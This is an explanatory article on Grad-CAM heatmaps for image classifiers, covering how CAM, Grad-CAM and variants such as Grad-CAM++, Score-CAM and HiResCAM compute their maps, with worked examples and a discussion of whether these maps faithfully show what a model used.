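# Grad-CAM heatmaps and the concepts an image classifier uses

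## Heatmaps, concepts and what a faithful explanation must do

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the parts that supposedly mattered for a classifier's prediction. If the classifier labels a photograph "boat", the overlay might be red on the hull and blue elsewhere. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one way to produce a heatmap. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are image models that slide small learned filters over a picture. It now belongs to a large family of methods. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on these methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* and caution that a heatmap is "not a complete explanation of a neural network".

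A heatmap shows where in an image the classifier responded, but not which properties it responded to. A red patch over a hull, for example, does not show whether the classifier responded to the colour of the paint or the curve of the bow. Researchers have therefore compared heatmaps with explanations that name properties and rules, such as "a boat, because it has a hull and a sail". These explanations come from neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a reasoning component. Judging between the two kinds of explanation requires some background on how a CNN reaches its answer and what makes an explanation of that answer correct.

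### From pixels to a class score

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers (red, green and blue). A CNN passes this grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small window of weights called a filter, for example three positions by three, slides across the grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers under the window and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the pattern in the weights. The sums from one filter form a new grid called a feature map, or channel, with one value per position. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) usually then sets negative values to zero. The weights come from training, which adjusts them over many labelled images to reduce errors.

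A layer has many filters, and the next layer's filters run over all the feature maps they produce. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. A single value deep in the network therefore depends on a large area of the photograph and can respond to something more complex than an edge, such as an eye or a patch of fur. Late feature maps still keep the rough spatial layout of the picture, so the top left of the map corresponds to the top left of the picture. In VGG-16, a CNN that researchers have used to test many heatmap methods, each feature map of the last convolutional layer has only 14 by 14 positions.

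The final layers turn the feature maps into one number per class. Some networks average each feature map and take a weighted sum of the averages. Others, VGG-16 among them, use fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the layout disappears. The number that comes out for class $c$ is the class score, or logit, $y^c$. A last function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

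$$p^c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_{k} e^{y^k}}$$

The softmax probability of "boat" can rise merely because the score for "car" has fallen. This is a reason to explain the score before the softmax, which Grad-CAM uses.

A heatmap also needs some measure of how much each number mattered, and the commonest is the gradient. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain it in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* with a single pixel. Raise its red value from 232 to 233, leave the rest of the image alone, and suppose that the cat score (a percentage in their example) slips from 96.5 to 96.4. Dividing the change in the score by the change in the input gives an estimate of the sensitivity of the score to that value:

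$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{y^c(x + \delta e_i) - y^c(x)}{\delta}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $e_i$ picks out its $i$-th value and $\delta$ is a small step. In the example, the sensitivity is minus 0.1 percentage points per step of red. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities for all the values. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one forward and one backward pass, so the network doesn't have to be run separately for every pixel. Plotting the absolute size of each entry at its pixel produces the simplest kind of heatmap. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still defines a saliency map this way. The same calculation can measure how sensitive the score is to a value inside a feature map, and Grad-CAM builds on gradients of that sort.

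The gradient is an exact measure, but only of how the score responds to a tiny change in one value. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against reading it as a list of the true causes of a prediction. For example, if a classifier's response to water has already reached its maximum, making the sea slightly less blue doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is near zero. But removing the sea entirely would lower the score.

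### Concepts, and systems that reason with them

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as grey, cube or striped, and that a model may or may not use. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides the search for concepts inside a CNN into studies of single neurons or filters and studies of whole layers. In a whole layer, a concept may correspond to a pattern across many values that no single filter carries.

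The same survey describes concepts as a link between learning and reasoning. A neuro-symbolic system uses that link by having a neural network produce symbols from the image and a reasoning part draw the conclusion from them. One of the survey's examples is the rule that if a train is long and it is a freight train, then it is a long freight train. The network's activations supply the two conditions and the rule supplies the conclusion, so a person who asks for the reason gets it in words. Similarly, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as the wing colour of a bird, and then predicts the class from those alone. Both kinds of explanation name the concepts behind a prediction, which a heatmap does not do, but they may not be correct.

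### Plausible and faithful

A hypothetical classifier is trained on photographs of boats, nearly all of them afloat. It learns to recognise water instead of boats, because water is easier to detect and gives almost the same accuracy. For a photograph of a fishing boat, a heatmap that marks the hull looks right but misrepresents the classifier. Painting out the boat hardly changes the score for "boat", but replacing the sea with a car park makes the score collapse. If another method's heatmap for the same photograph marks the waves, many people would think it was wrong, although it correctly shows what the classifier uses.

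*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. The paper is about language models, but its terms apply equally well to images. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The map of the hull is plausible but unfaithful. The map of the waves is faithful, though most people would find it implausible. The distinction is still used, for instance in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

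Asking people whether a heatmap looks good therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the heatmap with correct labels cannot establish faithfulness either, because an outline of the boat shows where the boat is, not what the classifier used. Even an explanation that improves people's decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with an explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

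*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and claims that the implausible explanations are the really useful ones. That is too strong as a general rule, since a broken method also produces implausible maps. It is true of the boat classifier, because its owner would learn something only from the map of the waves. The plausible map is harmful because, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out, it may deceive a user into thinking the model has a rationale it does not have. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

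Faithfulness comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. They observe that only a complete description of the model would be fully faithful, and nobody could read such a description of a deep network. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should stop looking for counterexamples that prove a method unfaithful, since there will always be one, and should ask whether the method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. For example, a heatmap method might be faithful enough for photographs of open sea but not for those of crowded harbours.

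The boat classifier has a real counterpart. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognised boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright watermark. The horses are the best-documented case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector classifier (not a CNN) that had learned from a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Instead of Grad-CAM, they used a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the individual pixels. On a picture of a horse and rider, the map was hottest in the lower left corner, over a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The case is convincing because the researchers also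 altered the images and checked how the classifier's output changed. When they cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened markedly. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They also tested a deep neural network on the same horse picture. Its map centred on the horse and rider, and its decision barely changed when the tag was removed.

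Water and source tags are confounders, features that go with the label in the training data but are not what the label means. A classifier that relies on water to recognize boats can score well on test images from the same collection and then fail on a boat on a trailer, so people use heatmaps to check for confounders before they trust a model. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM after adapting VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The model did well on further search results but reached only 82% on their test set. The heatmaps marked faces and hairstyles, and the model was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and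 retrained the model, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. If the heatmaps had marked stethoscopes while the classifier relied on hair, the same check would not have revealed the bias.

### Where, which concept, how combined

In the doctors' case, the map showed only a location, the face and hair. The researchers inferred that the classifier was using gender there, and supported this with the pattern of errors and the effect of the new pictures. Someone explaining an image classifier's decision may be claiming any of three things: where in the image the evidence lay, which concept the classifier used there, or how it combined concepts into the decision. Evidence for one of these is seldom evidence for the next.

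A heatmap that marks the waves can be right about where a boat classifier gets its evidence, but the claim that the classifier detects water is a separate one and may be false. The classifier may respond to blue, in which case a blue tarpaulin would count as evidence of a boat and a grey sea would not. Or it may respond to the texture of ripples, whatever their colour. Classifiers that respond to water, blue or ripples can all produce the same heatmap for the same photograph.

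*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from working models in which heatmaps don't show which concepts the network used. For three portraits that a network had assigned to the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, the heatmaps all marked the eye region. The researchers' analysis found different concepts there: large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and wrinkles and heavy tear sacs in the oldest face. For a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a red stripe on its head, the heatmap marked the head, above all the black eye and the stripe, but didn't show whether their colour or their shape had counted. When the researchers split the evidence by feature map, the largest contribution came from a dotted texture, which they located on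 the bird's torso. The concept that contributed most was therefore not where the heatmap was hottest, presumably because its contribution was spread over many pixels. The concept names deserve some caution, since Achtibat and colleagues assigned them by looking at example images and call that reading subjective.

A correct list of concepts still does not show how the classifier combined them. Suppose $w$ is 1 if there is water in the picture and 0 if not, $s$ is the same for a sail, and two imaginary classifiers both answer "boat" when their score exceeds 0.5. One computes $y = w \cdot s$, so it requires both water and a sail. The other computes $y = w + s$, so it needs only one of them. On a photograph of a yacht at sea, where $w = s = 1$, both classifiers use the same two concepts and answer "boat". Their gradients are also identical, since $\partial y / \partial w$ and $\partial y / \partial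 s$ equal 1 in both, so the gradients for this photograph cannot distinguish them. If the yacht is on a trailer away from water with its sail up, the product falls to 0 while the sum is 1, and only the second classifier answers "boat". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who treat heatmaps as faithful assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. That assumption is true of the sum but false of the product.

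Anyone can check how a neuro-symbolic system combines concepts by reading a rule such as "water and sail, therefore boat" and confirming that the reasoning part applies it. But the network decides when the symbol "water" switches on. If it does so for blue sky, the system still applies the rule as written, but a reader who takes "water" to mean water will misunderstand it. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice applies here too. They ask researchers to treat it as a claim when a model is said to be interpretable by design, and to test that claim by the same standards as any heatmap.

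## How Grad-CAM computes its heatmap

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on CNNs of one particular design. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed that slightly rearranging the last formula in such a network gives a heatmap for every class.

### Class activation mapping

CAM needs a network that goes straight from the last convolutional layer to the class scores by averaging each feature map (global average pooling) and taking a weighted sum of the averages (a single linear layer). Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$. The class score is

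$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

The weight is the same at every position, so the two sums can change places:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The grid of values $M_{ij}^c$ is the class activation map, and its average is the class score. A position with the value 6 contributes three times as much to the score as a position with the value 2. Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero, which hardly affects accuracy, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

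CAM does not work on networks that end in several fully connected layers, as many image classifiers of the time did. To use it on VGGnet, the family that includes VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues removed everything after the last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a linear layer, and retrained the network on 1.3 million photographs. Its error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The same procedure raised the error rate of AlexNet, an older CNN, from 42.6% to 51.1%. Arguably, a bigger problem than the lost accuracy is that the map explains the rebuilt network, so it is of little use to somebody who wants to know how the original reached its answer.

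### From class score to heatmap

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and takes the weights from gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues run the image through the network once, which gives them the feature maps and the class score before the softmax. They then run backpropagation from that score down to a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last. The result is one gradient for every value in every feature map. The average of these gradients over a feature map is the channel weight:

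$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive weight means that a slightly stronger response across the whole channel would raise the class score, and a negative weight means that it would lower the score. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A layer with two feature maps of four positions each is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that the feature maps $A^1$ and $A^2$, and their gradients $G^1$ and $G^2$ for some class, are

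$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel weights are $\alpha_1 = (2+0+0+0)/4 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = (0-1-1+0)/4 = -0.5$. The weighted sum and the heatmap follow:

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

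The upper left position has the highest value, the lower right has half that value, and the other two are zero. To display the heatmap, a program rescales the values so that the largest is 1, stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it according to the values.

On a network of the kind that CAM needs, Grad-CAM gives the same picture. There the score is a weighted sum of averages, so raising a single value $A_{ij}^k$ by 1 raises the score by $w_k^c/Z$. That gradient is the same at every position of the feature map, and so is its average:

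$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Each Grad-CAM weight is the corresponding CAM weight divided by the number of grid positions, which is 196 for a 14 by 14 grid. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes this factor. The main text of the Grad-CAM paper omits the factor and equates the two weights, while its appendix keeps it. Both treatments are defensible, because Zhou and colleagues sum each feature map instead of averaging it, which makes the factor 1. Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU, which CAM does not, so its heatmap is the positive part of CAM's. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this difference in a shorter paper on the method. In networks with more layers above the feature maps, the gradient can vary from position to position, as it does in the example, and its average is then only a summary.

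### What each step discards

The gradient approximates all the layers above the chosen one by their slopes at a single point. In VGG-16, these include three fully connected layers. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the network, and it is reliable only for small changes in the chosen layer's activations.

Averaging the gradients gives one weight per channel and discards their positions. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels with 196 positions each, so averaging reduces about 100,000 gradients to 512 weights. In the example, the score is sensitive to channel 1 only at the upper left, but Grad-CAM applies the channel's weight of 0.5 to the whole grid. As a result, the lower right position gets heat even though both gradients there are zero.

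The weighted sum does the opposite, keeping the positions but losing the separate channels. The 2 at the upper left comes from channel 1 alone, but a dozen channels with small contributions could have produced the same number. If channel 1 responded to grey surfaces and another channel to round outlines, knowing which one produced the value would be the best available clue to what the network used at that position. The sum discards this information, so the heatmap doesn't contain it.

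The ReLU removes evidence against the class. It sets both −1.5 and −0.5 to 0, the same value as a position with no response. Selvaraju and colleagues want to keep only the positions with evidence for the class, and they expect negative values to belong mostly to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes marked more than the target object, and localisation got worse.

Rescaling discards the size of the evidence. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, describe the usual form, min-max normalisation, in which the smallest value of the map becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

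$$\hat{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}$$

The example's values become 1 at the upper left and 0.5 at the lower right. Gradients a hundred times smaller would have produced the same heatmap, so deep red marks the strongest support for one class within one image, however weak that support is. Comparing the redness of two heatmaps therefore doesn't show which one reflects stronger support.

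Programs also differ in the score they start from. Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use the probability after the softmax, often because a model supplied by somebody else gives no easy access to the earlier score. This can change the map. The gradient of the probability $p^c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p^c \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_m p^m \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right)$$

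where $m$ runs over all the classes. The second term brings the scores of rival classes into the map.

### The layer and the grid

Selvaraju and colleagues choose the last convolutional layer as a compromise between capturing complex features, such as parts of objects, and keeping spatial layout. When they tried earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse towards the input, where each filter covers only a small area and responds to local detail. They judged the maps by how well they located the cat, so the comparison is evidence about plausibility more than about faithfulness. In a network with 200 layers, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the size of the layer's output changed.

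A late layer has a coarse grid. VGG-16 commonly takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each of the 14 by 14 positions stands for a square 16 pixels wide, though its value depends on a much larger area. Upsampling fills in the pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring positions. This blending is partly responsible for the soft outlines that make a heatmap seem to follow an object's shape. Thin objects can be missing from the heatmap. In one street scene, Grad-CAM failed to mark the bicycles, and Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that the low resolution was the cause. GoogLeNet's last grid is only 7 by 7, so Zhou and colleagues removed its final convolutional layers to get back to 14 by 14 before computing their class activation maps.

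### Other classes and counterfactual maps

The user can pick any class, whether or not the network predicted it, and backpropagation starts from that class's score alone. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" marks the cat and the map for "boxer" marks the dog. Choosing the class also helps users examine the network's mistakes. When VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a volcano "sandbar", the map for "sandbar" marked the foreground, and the map for "volcano" still marked the volcano. Grad-CAM can start from any output that has a gradient, so Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for captions and for answers to questions about a picture.

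A map for a class does not show that the network considered the class likely. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and dog, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. The map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They read this as robustness to such tampering, but a person who saw only that map would not know that the network had classified the picture as an airliner. The largest value before rescaling is more informative. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used a threshold on it to reject classes that the network had suggested but that were not in the picture.

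The counterfactual version of Grad-CAM looks for evidence against a class. It reverses the sign of every gradient and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. In the 2-by-2 example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.5 and the heatmap becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The counterfactual map marks positions that the ReLU set to zero in the ordinary map. The two maps never overlap, and subtracting the counterfactual map from the ordinary one gives the full weighted sum. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, removing what lies at the positions marked in the counterfactual map would make the network more confident of the class. The gradients support this only for small changes. Painting a dog out of a picture is a large change, so the prediction needs to be tested on the altered image.

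### Guided Grad-CAM

A coarse patch over a cat doesn't show why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combine Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an earlier method that carries gradients back to the pixels. It changes the backward step at each ReLU to pass only positive gradients, and only at values that were positive in the forward pass. On its own, guided backpropagation produces a sharp picture of edges and textures, but the picture is nearly the same for "cat" as for "dog".

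Guided Grad-CAM is the product of the two, pixel by pixel:

$$L^c_{\text{guided}} = \mathrm{Up}(L^c) \odot B^c$$

Here $\mathrm{Up}$ upsamples to the size of the photograph, $B^c$ is the picture from guided backpropagation, and $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, but not the dog.

The stripes in the Guided Grad-CAM image are weak evidence that the network used stripes to predict "tiger cat", though Selvaraju and colleagues take them to be important for that prediction and may well be right. The image is the product of the Grad-CAM heatmap and the guided backpropagation image. Almost all of its dependence on the class comes from the heatmap, which supplies a blurred location. The stripes come from guided backpropagation, which hardly changes when the class does. A network that recognised the cat by its ears could still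 produce a picture full of stripes, as long as the stripes lay within the marked area and guided backpropagation picked them up.

### Other ways to weight the channels

In their review of the CAM family, Eshghi and colleagues describe most of the methods as a weighted sum of feature maps followed by a function such as the ReLU. Many variants change only the weights.

Grad-CAM++ is a response to pictures with several objects of one class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, imagine three feature maps of 80 positions that respond at 15, 4 and 2 positions, with a gradient of 1 wherever there is a response and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the object with the small footprint fades from the heatmap even if it matters just as much. Grad-CAM++ therefore replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

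$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{kc} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right), \qquad a_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}$$

The expression for $a_{ij}^{kc}$ is a simplified one that Lerma and Lucas derive from the formula in common implementations, and it applies wherever the gradient is not zero. In the imaginary case it gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together. But when Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16, a real network, on 10,000 photographs, they found that the term added to the 2 is usually tiny, so $a_{ij}^{kc}$ stays close to one half. Rescaling the heatmap removes any constant factor, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM without the negative gradients, and the correction for small footprints that motivated it has almost no effect. Lerma and Lucas also dispute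 the derivation, which tries to determine many unknowns from one equation per class. Their measurements are the stronger objection, since a formula with a faulty derivation might still have worked.

XGrad-CAM keeps the negative gradients and averages them unevenly, so that a gradient counts for more where the feature map is strong. *Cluster-CAM* (2023), a paper on a related method, gives the weight as

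$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k} \, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

With this weight, the total that channel $k$ adds to the map before the ReLU equals the sum of its values times their gradients. This sum is a linear estimate of how much the score would drop without the channel. Ablation-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, measures the drop directly by removing one feature map at a time and recording how much the class score changes. This avoids assuming that the network is linear, but the layers above have to run again for every channel.

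In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) also do without gradients and instead test each channel on the photograph itself. They enlarge the channel's feature map to the size of the image, rescale it to values between 0 and 1 and multiply the image by it, which darkens the image wherever the channel did not respond. The network then scores the darkened image, and the channel's weight depends on how far that score exceeds the score of a baseline image. As one piece of evidence against gradients, they show a picture with three feature maps, of which the one over an animal's head had the largest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, but raised the score least when used as a mask. The two measures of importance therefore disagree, but this counts against Grad-CAM only if the score of a darkened photograph is the better measure.

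In the algorithm that Wang and colleagues print, Score-CAM uses a softmax over the channels to turn their scores into weights, so every weight is positive. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, they contain no negative values, and the final ReLU changes nothing. A channel that responds to the dog can get a very small weight in the map for "cat", but it can't lower the map's values. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism, that Score-CAM may stress regions with strong responses that are irrelevant to the class.

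Different weights can produce the same heatmap. In the 2-by-2 example, XGrad-CAM gives the two channels weights of about 1.33 and −1, and Grad-CAM++ gives them about 0.14 and 0, but after rescaling, both heatmaps are identical to Grad-CAM's. The two feature maps never respond at the same position, so any method that gives channel 1 a positive weight and channel 2 a weight of zero or less produces this heatmap. Score-CAM would give channel 2 a positive weight, so its heatmap would also highlight the other two corners. In a real layer, hundreds of channels overlap, and their relative weights determine which positions are hottest.

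### The family in 2026

Eshghi and colleagues still recommend methods of the Grad-CAM type as the first thing to try, because they are quick and convenient. They need only one forward and one backward pass, whereas Score-CAM needs a forward pass for each channel, which means 512 for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Some newer methods combine the two approaches. For example, gScoreCAM uses gradients to select the most promising channels and scores only those, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Finer-CAM keeps the weighting but changes the target from one class's score to the difference between two classes' scores, $y^c - y^d$, so that the map shows, for example, what favours one bird species over a similar one. The review finds no single weighting rule that is faithful, sharp, quick to compute and applicable to any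 model, and newer methods do not reliably beat older ones.

Researchers continue to propose new rules. Sahar and colleagues propose ADAPT-CAM, which measures both the size of a channel's gradients and how quickly they change around the current values. They reason that a gradient is a poor guide where it is about to change, so the method reduces the influence of channels with rapidly changing gradients. It sets the strength of the reduction separately for each image.

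A more basic difficulty is that many current image models are not CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token draw on all the others through a mechanism called attention. It has no CNN-style feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to it must decide which internal numbers to use instead and how to arrange them in a grid. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that do this and found that most did not fully explain how. A popular software library takes the tokens just before a block's attention step, while other versions use the attention values themselves or the output of a later step. This choice affects what the heatmap means, so two "Grad-CAM" heatmaps for the same transformer and photograph can show different things. Repeated attention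 also mixes information across the picture, so deep in the network a token may no longer stand mainly for its own patch.

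## Whether the marked places are places the model used

In the 2-by-2 example, Grad-CAM gave the lower right position half as much heat as the hottest one, although both gradients there were zero. Someone who saw that heatmap would conclude that the network used something in the lower right of the picture. Whether it did depends on what the network does with its feature maps after the last convolutional layer, and for one simple design, arithmetic gives an exact answer.

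### One weight for a whole channel

Suppose that a single fully connected layer turns the two feature maps into the class score. Such a layer has a separate weight for every position of every channel. If channel 1 responds to round outlines, the layer can count a round outline in the upper left as evidence for the class and ignore one in the lower right. In a linear layer, the gradient for a value is simply the weight of that value, so $G^1$ and $G^2$ are the layer's weights. Multiplying each weight by the matching value gives the contribution of each position:

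$$G^1 \odot A^1 + G^2 \odot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -3 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four numbers add up to 4, which is the class score if the layer has no constant term. The upper left adds 8, two positions subtract 3 and 1, and the lower right adds nothing. Grad-CAM's heat in the lower right comes entirely from the averaging. If the value of channel 1 there rose from 2 to 200, the score would still be 4, but Grad-CAM's value there would rise from 1 to 100 and become the highest in the map.

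Averaging can also hide a position that the network used. A channel with a weight of 3 in the upper left and −1 at the other three positions has an average weight of zero, so Grad-CAM drops it, even if a strong response in the upper left supplied most of the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe the problem in general terms. Each channel enters Grad-CAM's sum with the same relative sizes as in its feature map, and with either the same pattern of signs or the exact reverse. If the later layers treat the channel differently at different positions, the heatmap cannot show it. Their alternative, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), leaves out the averaging and multiplies gradients and feature maps position by position:

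$$H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

In the example, HiResCAM marks only the upper left. It needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM, so it takes no more time.

A better choice of channel weights would not solve the problem. Channel 1 responds with 4 in the upper left and 2 in the lower right, so any single positive weight will give the lower right half as much as the upper left. XGrad-CAM, for example, gives channel 1 a weight of 1.33. The channel's total contribution is then 8, which is correct, but 2.67 of it falls in the lower right when all of it belongs in the upper left.

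### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for any CNN that ends in one fully connected layer, provided that the user applies it to the last convolutional layer. Write $w_{ij}^{kc}$ for the weight that links position $(i,j)$ of channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ for the constant term. The class score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_{ij}^{kc} A_{ij}^k$$

The gradient of the score with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is $w_{ij}^{kc}$. The inner sum is therefore the HiResCAM value at position $(i,j)$ before the ReLU, and these values plus the constant term add up to the score. If every channel's value at one position became zero, the score would change by exactly that position's HiResCAM value. A position with a positive value raised the score, and one with a value of zero had no net effect. Likewise, in a linear regression $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, $w_1 x_1$ is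 the part of the prediction that comes from $x_1$. Grad-CAM replaces each channel's weights with their average, so its values do not add up to the score in this way.

The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or maps from earlier layers. In those cases the gradient is only the local slope of a function that may be nonlinear. Suppose an imaginary boat classifier computes $y = w \cdot s$, where $w$ is the value at a position over water and $s$ is the value at a position over a sail. If both values are 1, each gradient is also 1, so multiplying gradients by values credits each position with 1. The credits add up to 2, although the score is only 1.

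Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, relates this error to a standard way of dividing credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average amount that a player adds to a team's result over all the orders in which the players could join. In the boat example, the players are the two positions. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Cai proves that HiResCAM computes the Shapley values of the grid positions if a linear approximation replaces the layers above them. That approximation is exact for one linear layer, but not for layers that multiply or saturate. Cai also derives a correction from the curvature of the function. For the product $w \cdot s$, it subtracts one half from each credit and gives the right answer, but in a deep network it remains approximate.

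Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that was both class-specific and exact for every CNN. For sensitive uses, they recommend either a network that ends in one fully connected layer, explained with HiResCAM, or a network that suits CAM, explained with CAM. This is sensible advice for someone about to train a model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a VGG-16 already in use.

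### How far the maps differ on real photographs

To find out how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin trained two CNNs on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, with the objects outlined. They used 7,087 images for training and 1,449 others for testing. The networks were variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, each ending in one fully connected layer. The researchers computed the L2 distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact map of contributions. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all positions. In the 2-by-2 example, the two rescaled maps differ by 0.5 at one position and agree at the others, so the distance is 0.5.

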